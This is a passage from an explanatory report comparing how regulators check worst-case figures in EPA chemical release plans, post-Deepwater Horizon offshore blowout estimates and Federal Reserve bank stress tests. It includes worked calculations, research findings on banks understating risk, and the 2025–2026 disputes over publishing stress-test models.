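EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration provide a free program, RMP\*Comp, that does these calculations. An inspector can use it to recalculate a distance in minutes, without the decades of work that went into the NRC's codes. The inspector can do most of the remaining checks by looking at the site, to see whether the vessel reported as the largest really is, whether the dike is the stated size and whether trees surround the site. The written limits are harder to check, because the inspector has to find out whether staff obey them on a busy day. Part 68 also provides for periodic audits of the plans, after which the agency can require corrections.

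There seems to be little public evidence on how often the submitted distances are wrong. This would be one of the easier error rates for a regulator to measure, by taking a random sample of plans, visiting the sites and running the program again.

The rule leaves a large gap because it doesn't require operators to use EPA's tables. They may choose any recognised model that accounts for the prescribed conditions, and EPA suggests this to operators who think its tables overstate the danger. In one of EPA's own examples, a spill of the toxic liquid acrylonitrile, the table gives a distance of 2.9 miles, while two other models give 1.3 and 1.0 miles on the same assumptions. An operator could try all three and submit the shortest distance, much as a reactor operator could discard unwelcome sets of 59 runs.

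If the model is proprietary, the operator must give the agency access to it and, on request, explain to local emergency planners how it differs from public ones. J. J. Keller (2022), a compliance publisher, reproduces this part of the rule. Access lets a competent inspector rerun the calculation and vary the inputs, which is far better than reading a summary, but the operator can still choose the model that gives the most convenient answer. EPA's position is awkward because its own chlorine table came from a contractor's proprietary models. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledged that outsiders could not readily review these models, and supplied a description instead.

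### The case for a fixed scenario, and the dispute over ten minutes

EPA wanted an analysis that was simple and comparable between sites. If one plant reports a worst-case distance of 14 miles and another reports 2, local officials know which to visit first, even if neither distance is accurate. Bank regulators set common scenarios partly for the same reason. A fixed scenario also rules out optimistic choices, such as the leaking hose in the hypothetical tank example.

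A single scenario fixed by rule will be wrong for many sites, and the industry argued about this before the rule was final. EPA first proposed assuming that the vessel fails instantaneously. After criticism, it changed the assumption in 1995 to a release over ten minutes.

Marx and Cornwell (1996), in *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program*, objected that the new version could overestimate or underestimate the release rate. They compared three ammonia tanks, each twice the size of the one before, with the same three-inch outlet pipe. If the pipe breaks, ammonia escapes from any of them at 93 kilograms a second, because the flow depends on the size of the hole and the pressure. The ten-minute rule gives the same rate for the middle tank, whose size they had chosen to produce that match, but half that rate for the small tank and double for the large one.

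The point about the small tank is good, because a broken pipe is a fairly ordinary accident, and if it releases gas faster than the official worst case, the official case is too mild. The point about the large tank is less convincing. A rate of 186 kilograms a second is impossible through a three-inch hole, but a tank that splits open has a much bigger hole. Marx and Cornwell preferred a "credible" worst case, which would have reopened the argument about scenarios that EPA was trying to end. They were also consultants who used a proprietary model of the kind they recommended.

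Industry still considers the prescribed case far-fetched. The Chlorine Institute's *Guidance on Estimating the Area Affected by a Chlorine Release* follows many of EPA's assumptions but warns that most are "highly unlikely to occur". EPA itself describes the assumed weather as rare and unlikely to last. At the prescribed wind speed of 1.5 metres per second, a cloud would take more than four hours to drift 14 miles and more than seven to drift 25.

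For this reason EPA strongly urges communities not to base emergency plans on the worst-case distances, and recommends using the alternative scenarios instead. It regards distances beyond about 6 to 10 miles as very coarse estimates, with almost no measurements to support them. Evacuating everyone within 25 miles might do more harm than the gas, and a fire chief who tried to plan for it might reasonably conclude that planning was hopeless.

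The rule also takes no account of likelihood. A plant with new valves and well-trained staff reports the same distance as a badly run plant with the same tank. The operator can improve the number only by holding less in one vessel, containing it better or moving it. Those changes are useful, but most of what prevents accidents doesn't affect the number.

The prescribed worst case also doesn't cover several vessels failing together. EPA has confirmed that an operator need not add together the contents of two connected vessels if a closed valve separates them. If the owner of the 90-ton vessel replaced it with nine 10-ton ones, the reported distance at an urban site would fall from 14 miles to 4.4, and it would stay at 4.4 even with ninety such vessels. The change would reduce the danger if one vessel failed, but not if an earthquake or a fire broke all nine.

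### What the chlorine trials found

For past chlorine accidents, the models predicted significant health effects as far as 10 kilometres away, but the casualties were all close to the source (Hanna et al., 2016). Casualties are a crude check on the models, since many people would have been indoors, but the gap was large enough to need explaining. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2019), nobody had measured a rapid release on a realistic scale.

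In the Jack Rabbit trials in the Utah desert, researchers released one or two tons of liquefied chlorine at a time in 2010. In 2015 and 2016 they released between 5 and 20 tons at a time, with instruments up to 11 kilometres (7 miles) downwind. Utah Valley University (2017) concluded that the results were consistent with the distances in the *Emergency Response Guidebook*, which US firefighters use for chemical spills. Fire Engineering's *Catastrophic Hazmat Releases and Emergency Responders* reports that the downwind guidance held true for the full 7 miles.

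This is reassuring about the guidebook, but it does not settle whether EPA's distances are too long. EPA's table gives 13 miles for a 20-ton release in open country, nearly twice the distance to the farthest instruments. A 90-ton release is more than four times as large.

The trials do make very short estimates look doubtful. Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a specialist blog, compared two editions of the Chlorine Institute's guidance. For 90 tons of chlorine and an endpoint of 3 parts per million, the fourth edition gave a worst-case distance of nearly 42 miles and the sixth about a third of a mile. Oddly, the sixth also gave a slightly longer distance for 17 tons than for 90. If a regulator had let the industry supply the model, the worst-case distance could have shrunk more than a hundredfold with no change to the tanks. The institute issued another edition in 2019, after working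 with the Department of Homeland Security.

### The rule after 2024

EPA has revised the program repeatedly since 2017, but the disputes have mostly been about accident prevention and public information. The section that defines the worst-case scenario has hardly changed since 1999.

Amendments in 2024 required some plants to hire third-party auditors. These audits cover the plant's prevention measures, so they would not usually test its worst-case distance. In February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw much of the 2024 rule. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) describes two options for the audit requirement: abolish it, or keep it for ten years for plants with two reportable accidents in five years. EPA also proposed to remove the map from its public database of plans.

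Outsiders already have difficulty checking the worst-case figures. A 1999 law restricts public access to that part of the plans, as Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* reports, so a local newspaper cannot simply download every plant's distance and recalculate it.

EPA argues that the older rules were working because reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) replies that 335 accidents in that period had effects beyond the site. Neither figure is much evidence about the worst case, because ten years of ordinary accidents might not reveal serious flaws in a rule meant for very rare disasters.

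The changes were still a proposal in August 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), and EPA had planned to finish the rule late in the year. Unless EPA finishes it, plants must comply with most of the 2024 requirements, including the audits, from 10 May 2027.

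## Offshore oil wells: recalculating the worst blowout after Deepwater Horizon

A company planning an exploration well has to estimate how fast oil would escape from rock that nobody has drilled yet, whereas the owner of a chlorine tank knows how much is in it. Two competent engineers can therefore reach very different estimates for the same well, even when they assume the same accident. Since 2010 the US offshore regulator has calculated its own estimates for companies' drilling plans and compared them with the companies'.

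The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling in April 2010, when a BP well called Macondo blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. An agency called BOEMRE replaced it soon afterwards. In 2011 the government split BOEMRE into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), which leased the seabed and checked the worst-case figures, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which handled safety and spill plans.

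### Which reservoirs count

The worst-case discharge is the largest amount of oil that could flow from an uncontrolled well in one day, counting every producible reservoir open to the well. The flow is usually highest on the first day, according to BOEM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for operators.

Drillers bore one stretch of hole, line it with steel casing and cement, and then drill deeper. BOEM assumes that the casing holds, so only the reservoirs in the unlined stretch can flow. Suppose a well passes through three layers of oil-bearing sand, A, B and C, and the crew lines that stretch before drilling on to the company's main targets, D and E. The worst blowout could happen earlier, while A, B and C are open, so BOEM calculates the flow for each group and uses the larger figure. A sand 15 feet thick is enough to qualify a Gulf lease as capable of production, but some thinner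 sands also produce oil, so the operator must include every sand that could flow.

The operator must also assume that no drill pipe obstructs the hole, that the blowout preventer (a stack of emergency valves on the seabed) is missing, and that loose rock does not plug the well. The assumptions about the reservoir are less extreme. BOEM asks for roughly the best result the operator can expect from drilling there, not the greatest conceivable thickness combined with the greatest conceivable permeability (how easily fluid moves through the rock). If each had a one-in-ten chance and the two were independent, both would occur in only one well in a hundred.

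*Worst Case Discharge (WCD)* (Burgess, 2017), a presentation by the head of the BOEM section that checks these estimates, calls the worst-case discharge a "best case exploration mode". The rock that would make the company the most money would also cause the biggest spill. A discharge figure that looked low compared with what the company was telling its investors about the same field would therefore need further checking.

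### What BP filed and what came out

Before Macondo, plans contained little information to support the worst-case figure. BP's plan of March 2009 gave 162,000 barrels a day. One might expect the blowout to have shown that this was too low, but the real flow was well under half of it. The public figures during the spill were the ones that were too low, as National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *The Amount and Fate of the Oil*, a draft staff paper, recounts:

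| Date | Estimate | Barrels a day |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | BP's drilling plan, worst case | 162,000 |
| 24 April 2010 | Coast Guard and BP, public | up to 1,000 |
| 28 April | Government, public | up to 5,000 |
| Early May | BP, worst case given to responders | 60,000 |
| 27 May | Government's Flow Rate Technical Group | 12,000 to 25,000 |
| 10 June | Flow Rate Technical Group | 20,000 to 40,000 |
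| 15 June | Flow Rate Technical Group and two cabinet secretaries | 35,000 to 60,000 |

The first public figure, 1,000 barrels a day, apparently came from BP without supporting documents. The second came from a government scientist who looked at the oil leaving the broken pipe and assumed an opening 40 centimetres wide, a speed of 15 centimetres a second and a mixture that was half oil, which gives about 5,100 barrels a day. The scientist thought the speed could be anywhere from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, for a range of 2,400 to 10,000 barrels, and left out a second leak. The scientist called the estimate very rough and meant it as a warning that 1,000 was far too low, but it remained the official figure for a month.

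On 12 May BP released thirty seconds of video of the main leak. Within a day, at least three outside scientists had made much higher estimates of the flow, which BP had said there was no way to estimate accurately. Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer at Purdue University, used software to track the billows in the plume and, after seeing video of the second leak, estimated the flow at about 50,000 barrels of oil a day.

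The Flow Rate Technical Group recruited Wereley, but its first range was still misleading. The range of 12,000 to 25,000 barrels a day consisted of its video analysts' minimum estimates. Several analysts had also produced maximums above 50,000, which the group did not release. The estimate improved greatly in mid-June, after a pressure sensor near the top of the well indicated about 60,000.

The 162,000 barrels a day in BP's plan and the 60,000 that escaped are not quite comparable, because the damaged blowout preventer was still on the well. An internal BP document put the flow without it at up to about 100,000 barrels a day, so BP's planning figure was still on the safe side. But responders had little reason to trust that figure. A senior official told the commission's staff that the Coast Guard did not find it credible, and within days responders were working with lower worst cases. They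 maintain that they scaled their efforts to a worst case throughout and ignored the low public estimates.

In June 2010 the US government issued a notice requiring companies to submit the assumptions and calculations behind their worst-case blowout estimates. BOEM's *Information Requirements for Exploration Plans, Development and Production Plans* (2015) replaced that notice and kept the requirement.

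### How the regulator recalculates the flow

BOEMRE's *Worst Case Discharge Overview* (2011) sets out the procedure. A small team first checks that the plan is complete enough to review. A geoscientist then examines the seismic data (images of the rock made with sound waves), verifies the operator's maps, and checks the "analogs", the nearby wells the operator used to guess what the new one will find. The geoscientist also decides which sands could flow.

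An engineer then runs two programs. One simulates how oil moves through the reservoir to the well. The other, called nodal analysis, calculates how much can flow up the well. Both specialists present their results to their supervisors. If the regulator's figure is higher than the operator's, the staff record which assumptions or calculations explain the difference.

The operator must then send more data, ask for a meeting or accept the regulator's figure. BOEM pursues the matter only when the operator's figure is lower than its own, so the final figure will tend to be the larger of the two estimates. This adds some caution even if neither side is biased.

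A standard formula for flow into a well shows what the two sides are usually arguing about:

$$q = \frac{k\,h\,\Delta p}{141\,\mu B\,\left(\ln(r_e/r_w) - 0.75\right)}$$

Here *q* is the flow in barrels a day, *k* is the permeability in millidarcies, *h* is the thickness of the sand in feet, and Δ*p* is the pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi), that pushes oil from the rock into the hole. The denominator contains the oil's viscosity (*μ*), its shrinkage as gas leaves it (*B*), and the radii of the reservoir and the hole.

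In a hypothetical well, the formula's denominator is 1,480 and the available pressure is 3,000 psi. The target sand is 50 feet thick with a permeability of 200 millidarcies. Permeability times thickness is 10,000, and the formula gives about 20,000 barrels a day. A shallower sand is 80 feet thick with a permeability of 500 millidarcies, so the product is 40,000 and the formula gives about 81,000 barrels a day at the same pressure.

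Carrying that much oil up the hole would use up some of the pressure. Suppose friction takes 1,500 psi at 50,000 barrels a day and rises with the square of the flow. The well would then flow at about 19,000 barrels a day from the target and 46,000 from the shallower sand, the rates at which the rock supplies as much as the hole can carry. An operator who reported only the target would understate the worst-case daily flow by more than half.

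Friction also affects how much an error in the rock data matters. Doubling the permeability of the target raises its flow by about 70%, to 32,000. Doubling it in the shallower sand raises the flow by less than a quarter, because the hole is already the main constraint. For the most productive wells, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the model of flow up the hole, and the regulator's figure can be wrong as well as the developer's. BOEMRE noted in 2011 that the industry's software was not fully developed for uncontrolled flow. BOEM's *Worst Case Discharge Determination* lists several later studies of how oil and gas move through wide pipes at high speed.

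### Other companies' wells

The regulator's main advantage is its data. Operators must hand over their drilling results, including logs (instrument readings taken down the hole), rock cores and pressure measurements. They must also supply seismic surveys on request. The regulator generally keeps survey data confidential for 2 to 25 years, according to the Department of the Interior's *Budget Justifications and Performance Information Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

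A company may therefore estimate permeability from an old public well five miles away while BOEM has core samples from a competitor's discovery nearby. This gives BOEM a kind of independence that the NRC lacked when it and the fuel vendors both relied on temperature readings from one Norwegian reactor. Only BOEM can see all the companies' measurements, and because the companies have already paid for them, it can check a figure without the expense of drilling another well.

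When BOEM disagrees with an operator, it identifies the parameters responsible, such as thickness or permeability, and will discuss the public data. It does not reveal a competitor's results, so the operator may have to answer an argument without seeing the best evidence for it. That seems acceptable, because the operator can still submit its own evidence.

The quality of the pool also depends on what companies submit. In 2017 Burgess still listed missing well data among the four main problems with submissions. The pool contains little data for areas where few companies have drilled or surveyed. In Cook Inlet, Alaska, the regulator has only one modern three-dimensional seismic survey, although the law requires at least six lease sales there by 2032. The Department of the Interior asked for $3 million to obtain more.

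### Fifty-nine disagreements

By 22 March 2011, BOEMRE's staff had received 143 requests to verify a worst-case figure and had completed 128 reviews. They had asked operators for more data in 46 cases. BOEMRE's figure was higher than the operator's in 59 of the completed reviews, or 46%.

A count of nearly half is not in itself a sign that operators were understating their worst cases, though some may have been. If two people estimate the same uncertain quantity and neither tends to go high or low, the second estimate will exceed the first about half the time, which here would be 64 cases out of 128.

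BOEMRE also did not say how large the differences were, how many operators changed their figures afterwards, or how often the operator had the better argument. The 59 cases might include many gaps of 2% and a few of 200%, and only the large ones would matter much for a spill plan. No later count appears to be public, although BOEM records the differences and could publish their sizes without revealing operators' geological data.

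BOEMRE listed several faults in the operators' estimates. Some operators named a single target sand and ignored the others in the open hole. Some ignored shallower sands that could flow faster, and others planned to drill well below the target without considering what was there. Operators planning several wells did not always say which one could have the worst blowout. Some overlooked recent public data, and many did not document the permeability, thickness or pressure they had used.

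Most of these are errors in the scenario, and a regulator who only reran the operator's calculation would have missed them. BOEMRE could find them because its geoscientists started from the geology and decided for themselves which sands to include. By 2017, Burgess's main complaints were about inconsistent or missing data and analogs that operators had not tied to particular reservoirs. Operators may have learned to choose the right sands, but these complaints come from a presentation on how to fill in the forms, which would probably focus on paperwork anyway.

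BOEM also warns operators that an "adequate" figure may still rest on poor analogs or on calculations whose errors cancel out, as they did for the hypothetical storage tank. Here, though, the reviewers can see the errors because they have a separate value for each input.

### What the figure decides

BSEE uses BOEM's results in two decisions, one about the operator's spill-response plan and one about the equipment for stopping the flow. The plan must show that the operator can respond to a worst-case discharge. The equipment may include a capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves that a ship lowers onto a blown-out well. The operator must also name a rig that could drill a relief well to reach and plug the blown-out well, and estimate how long that would take. The estimated total spill is the daily flow rate multiplied by that time, unless the operator shows that the flow would decline.

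The worst-case blowout rate can change once drilling starts. If a well finds more than the company expected, the company must submit a higher rate before it drills more wells under a revised plan. If it finds less, the company may submit a lower rate or keep the old one. A new well nearby or a change of target, depth or casing can also require a new calculation. Burgess describes an imaginary lease with an approved rate of 100,000 barrels a day and a spill plan that covers 300,000. A new owner wants to drill shallower targets and submits a rate of 29,000, with a spill plan that covers 34,000. The new rate may be correct, but BOEM evaluates it afresh.

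Spill plans have made poor use of the worst-case estimate. Regulators traditionally compared it with the rated daily capacity of the operator's skimmers, the machines that collect oil from the water. Caplis, a BSEE official, points out in *How Much is Enough?* that BP's plan listed 492,000 barrels a day of capacity, three times its worst case and more than seven times the actual flow. Oil still reached shores across the Gulf. The ratings assume thick pools of oil, but real spills spread into thin patches.

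BSEE also simulated responses to nine worst-case blowouts. Skimming removed between 5% and 56% of the oil, usually less than 20%. The share had no consistent relationship with the ratio of skimming capacity to discharge, and weather affected it more. A regulator could correct a discharge estimate from 40,000 to 50,000 barrels a day and get 10,000 more barrels of skimmer capacity on paper, with little effect on how much oil reached the beaches. The correction probably matters more for capping equipment, which has to withstand the flow, than for skimmers. Practice may also help. *Oil and Gas*, a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, records that since 2013 the government has planned at least one unannounced drill a year that simulates a worst-case blowout and includes a containment company.

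### Changes in 2025 and 2026

BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) included a plan to update the rules on spill-response plans, which had last changed substantially 28 years earlier. BSEE does not seem to have published a proposal since.

Other proposals concern prevention and equipment more than the estimate itself. In February 2026, BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) proposed revising a 2023 rule on blowout preventers. *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (Schuler, 2026) describes a proposal to loosen requirements for containment equipment, relief rigs and spill plans in exploratory drilling off Arctic Alaska. BSEE (2026) set a 5 October deadline for comments on that proposal. If relief rigs are allowed to be further away, a blowout could last longer and spill more oil in total, even though the most it could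 spill in one day would stay the same.

On 10 July 2026 the Secretary of the Interior merged BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that critics say the merger reverses the reforms that followed Deepwater Horizon. The Department of the Interior replies in *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* that the disaster came mainly from failures by companies, that existing regulations remain in force and that a separate office will still collect the revenue.

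The merger probably affects the worst-case figures less than the critics fear. The people who check those figures already worked for the leasing bureau, in the same group that assesses what the oil is worth. That arrangement was never ideal, but it is how they come to know the rock so well. Staffing is a more immediate concern. The department's budget request for 2027 would cut the combined agency from 1,096 full-time posts to 874, while adding six engineers in the Gulf to speed up drilling permits. The request doesn't show how many of the lost posts belong to people who check discharge estimates.

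A dispute over another BP project shows how hard these estimates are for outsiders to judge. In 2025 BOEM declined to approve BP's plan for Kaskida, an ultra-deepwater field in the Gulf, and required changes, according to Earthjustice's *Federal Government Rejects Development Plan for BP's First Completely New Oilfield*. The government approved the project in March 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026). Environmental groups sued in April, and Bloomberg Law's *BP's New Deepwater Gulf Oil Project Draws Environmental Suit* (2026) reports that they filed in the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court.

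The groups allege that BP understated the worst-case spill by at least half a million barrels, according to Earthjustice's *Lawsuit Targets Trump Administration Approval of BP's New Ultra-Deepwater Drilling Project*. Turtle Island Restoration Network (2026) adds that the Interior Department adopted BP's figure. That could mean that nobody checked it properly, or that BOEM recalculated it and found it adequate. The size of the alleged error does not identify its cause, since an extra 5,000 barrels a day for 100 days would produce it, and so would a relief well that took longer to drill. An outsider would need the regulator's own calculation to tell which side is right, and BOEM may have based that calculation on confidential data from other companies' wells.

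## Bank stress tests: the regulator's model and the problem of publishing it

A bank can rearrange its holdings to suit its regulator's model, whereas an oil reservoir stays the same whatever formula BOEM applies to it. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) estimates how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession and uses the estimate to help set the bank's capital requirement. The Fed kept many details of its models secret until October 2025, when it published them after the banks sued. In September 2026 it adopted a rule under which it invites public comment on its models and scenarios every year.

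### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with plenty of it can lose money on loans and still repay its depositors. During the 2007–09 financial crisis, investors stopped believing what large banks told them about their mortgage losses. In 2009 officials tested 19 institutions against a deeper recession than forecasters expected, and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion. Nine raised private money within six months, according to *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) by Michael Barr, a Fed governor who worked at the Treasury during that first test.

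For the annual tests that followed, the Fed built its own models, which it runs on detailed loan data from the banks. This is much like the NRC's re-derivation, which also applies an independent method to data from the regulated company.

A scenario sets the path of 28 economic variables over a little more than two years. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58%. The models then estimate how many borrowers would default and how much the bank would recover from them.

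Take an invented bank with $900 billion of loans, and apply the average loss rates from the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*, which covers the 2026 test:

| Type of loan | Amount ($bn) | Loss rate | Loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 150 | 17.1% | 25.7 |
| Business loans | 350 | 9.0% | 31.5 |
| Commercial property | 100 | 8.8% | 8.8 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 1.5% | 4.5 |
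| Total | 900 | 7.8% | 70.5 |

Suppose the bank starts with $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less than their face value. If it earns $40 billion before these losses, its capital falls by about $30 billion, ignoring tax, and its capital ratio drops from 12% to 9%.

The Fed's formula for the "stress capital buffer" takes that drop and adds a year of planned dividends. If the bank plans to pay $6 billion, or 0.6% of its risk-weighted assets, the buffer is

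$$(12.0\% - 9.0\%) + 0.6\% = 3.6\%$$

Every large bank must also hold a minimum of 4.5%, and the most important ones must hold a surcharge on top. With a surcharge of 3.5%, this bank needs 11.6% in total. The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) lists the same requirement for Citigroup. A bank that falls below its requirement faces limits on dividends and share buybacks.

The hypothetical bank has $4 billion of capital to spare. If the Fed had projected $10 billion less in losses, the bank would have had $14 billion to spare and could have paid the extra $10 billion to shareholders. Each dollar cut from projected losses therefore frees a dollar of capital, until the buffer falls to its 2.5% floor.

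### The Fed's figures and the banks' own

The largest banks must also run the Fed's scenario through their own models and publish the results. For 2026, JPMorganChase's *2026 Annual Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Results Disclosure* (2026) and Wells Fargo's *Annual Company-Run Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Results* (2026) compare with the Fed's projections as follows:

| | JPMorgan, by the Fed | JPMorgan, by the bank | Wells Fargo, by the Fed | Wells Fargo, by the bank |
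|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses (% of loans) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Set aside for loan losses ($bn) | 95.0 | 95.6 | 58.0 | 35.9 |
| Income before losses ($bn) | 118.6 | 135.9 | 48.2 | 39.3 |
| Lowest capital ratio (%) | 12.6 | 12.4 | 9.2 | 9.5 |

Both banks projected much smaller loan losses than the Fed. According to *US banks more optimistic than Fed on loan losses*, all 20 banks that published their 2026 results did too. If each bank were equally likely to project higher or lower losses than the Fed, independently of the others, all 20 would be lower about once in a million tries. BOEMRE's reviews of oil wells showed no such one-sided pattern.

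The disagreement was smaller than the loan-loss figures suggest. JPMorgan projected about a quarter less in loan losses than the Fed, but it set aside almost as much money because it also built up reserves for later losses. Barr has pointed out that the Fed's models omit the accounting standard for those reserves, which banks have to follow. JPMorgan's projection of its lowest capital ratio was even slightly worse than the Fed's. The bank expected its risk-weighted assets to grow by $107 billion, which lowered its ratio by 0.8 percentage points by the end of the test.

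Wells Fargo's gap is more real because it set aside $22 billion less than the Fed projected, and lower income offset only part of that difference.

Earlier rounds were similarly mixed. *US banks underestimate loan losses in Fed stress test* found that the eight largest banks' projected loan losses were 34% below the Fed's in one round and 28% below in the round before. *US banks lowball loan pain, overstate trading hit in Fed tests* reports that in another round the same eight projected lower loan losses than the Fed but higher trading losses. Wells Fargo once projected a net loss of $17.1 billion where the Fed projected a gain of $4.8 billion, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Federal Reserve much more optimistic than banks on stress-test income*. After the 2024 test, JPMorgan Chase announced that one of the Fed's projections for the bank looked too favourable.

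These comparisons are poor evidence that banks skew their figures in their own favor. Doing so would do little to lower a bank's capital requirement, because the Fed sets the buffer from its own projection. The Fed also deliberately makes conservative choices to compensate for things the test leaves out, such as several banks getting into trouble at once. And because the recession is hypothetical, there are no actual losses to show whose model was better.

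### When a low figure saves capital

Researchers can find bias only where a bank's own estimate determines how much capital it must hold and can later be compared with actual losses, as with trading risk. Under the international Basel rules, a bank could calculate its own "value at risk", a loss that its trading should exceed on only one day in 100. The higher this figure, the more capital the bank had to hold. If the figure is accurate, losses should exceed it an average of about 0.63 times in a quarter with 63 trading days.

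Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted these breaches at 18 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2012. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had about 1.3 more breaches in the following quarter, an increase equal to twice the total number expected. The effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under strain. Some of this could be unintentional, since a market shock can reduce capital and make old risk models too optimistic at the same time. But Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng also found support for deliberate underreporting in the Basel penalties, which start only at the fifth breach in a year, so the benefit of underreporting changes abruptly at a known point.

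The evidence on ordinary loans is stronger. In 2007 German banks began to move their loans, one portfolio at a time, from fixed capital charges to charges based on their own estimates of default. For several years a bank could have loans under both systems, sometimes to the same company. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) used this overlap in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* and found that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. Loans under the banks' own models had lower capital charges than loans still under the fixed system but defaulted more often.

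Those loans also carried higher interest rates. This is the most damaging finding, because it suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk and charged borrowers for it while reporting a lower risk to the regulator. An honest modelling error would probably have made the interest rates too low as well.

In European stress tests, a third case, the regulator prescribes the scenario, but banks project the losses with their own models and supervisors review the results. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) used the published results for 2014 and 2016 to infer how each bank's projected losses responded to the economy. They then applied the 2014 relationships to the 2016 scenario and found that model changes reduced projected losses most at the banks whose losses would have risen most under their old models.

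This looks like banks adjusting their models until the results are tolerable, but a bank whose 2014 model was far too pessimistic would also have good reason to correct it. The paper relies on models inferred from the outside, so it cannot show whether each change was justified.

Some studies find no general tendency for banks to understate risk. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. They expected 74 breaches and found two. Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara (2017), in *Backtesting European Stress Tests*, compared the losses implied by European tests with those that banks later suffered, and found the tests informative and unbiased on average. They saw some signs that the tests underestimated losses in countries with already weak banking systems.

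These results are fairly consistent if the bias depends on how much an operator needs a low estimate. A bank with capital to spare may prefer a cautious estimate, to avoid the embarrassment of losses that exceed it. If so, a regulator with limited staff should first recalculate the estimates of the operators closest to their limits, as the NRC did with the reactors nearest their temperature limit.

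### How repeated tests lose information

When the regulator uses its own model, a bank can't bias the calculation, but the results can still become predictable. In *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, Glasserman and Tangirala (2015) found that projected losses for banks in both the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated, so anyone with the 2013 results could have predicted most of the 2014 ones.

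They attributed this to the process maturing into a routine. Results for different scenarios in the 2014 test were also highly correlated, so the milder scenario added little information beyond the harsher one.

An example shows why. One hypothetical bank has $100 billion of credit card loans, and another has $100 billion of loans on office buildings. In the first scenario, the card loans lose 16% and the office loans lose 8%. In the second, a deeper version of the same recession, they lose 20% and 10%. The second scenario is harsher but gives no new information about which bank is weaker. In a third scenario, where people keep their jobs but stop going to the office, the card loans might lose 5% and the office loans 20%. That would put the second bank in trouble, which neither of the first two scenarios would have revealed.

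Some predictability is desirable, since a bank whose loans have hardly changed should get a similar result. But real crises differ from one another. Glasserman and Tangirala warned that banks could tailor their holdings to a familiar test and create risks that are harder to detect. They proposed using more varied scenarios.

The Fed has adopted this only in part. According to Barr, it has run extra scenarios, including one that combined inflation with stagnation and one in which large non-bank trading partners failed, but these did not affect capital requirements. The scenarios that do set requirements have stayed similar. Unemployment peaked at 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, and house prices fell by 33% and 30% respectively. The main obstacle is that varying the scenarios makes a bank's requirement jump from year to year, and banks have complained about such jumps even under the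 present scenarios.

### The dispute over publishing the models

In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Fed. They argued that because the stress test sets binding requirements, it is in effect a regulation, so the Fed should have published its models and scenarios in draft and invited comments. Shortly before the suit, the Fed had announced that it would do so.

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) set out the plan. In October 2025 the Fed released each model's equations, variables and coefficients. It also proposed to seek comments on the scenarios every year, and on any material model change before adopting it. A change would be material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average across banks by 0.1.

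Barr voted against the proposal and predicted, in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), that banks would use the details to buy assets whose risk the models underestimate. Suppose a model gives two kinds of business loan the same 9% loss rate, but a bank's own analysts expect the second kind to lose 15% and to pay more interest. If the bank moves $50 billion from the first kind to the second, its likely loss in a recession rises by $3 billion, but its buffer stays the same. Many banks might find the same underestimate and hold large amounts of the same kind of loan.

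Barr also gave a past example of gaming. In the late 2010s some banks bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But as a real recession developed, a bank would have had to keep renewing them at prices that would soon have become prohibitive, so they reduced projected losses far more than they would have reduced real ones.

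Barr also objects that public comment pushes the models' loss estimates only downward, because banks will complain about models that overstate their losses and keep quiet about those that understate them. In its comment on the proposal, Bank of America asked the Fed to exclude old losses and losses from businesses that a bank has since left. That may be reasonable, since a bank can't lose more money in a business it has left, but it is the sort of comment Barr expected. The draft changes to the credit, trading and operational models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, worth roughly $115 billion.

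In the Fed staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) expected no material change in overall capital requirements. The proposal relied on a new model of bank income to offset most of the relaxation. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new model uses the industry's own estimates of some income and expenses.

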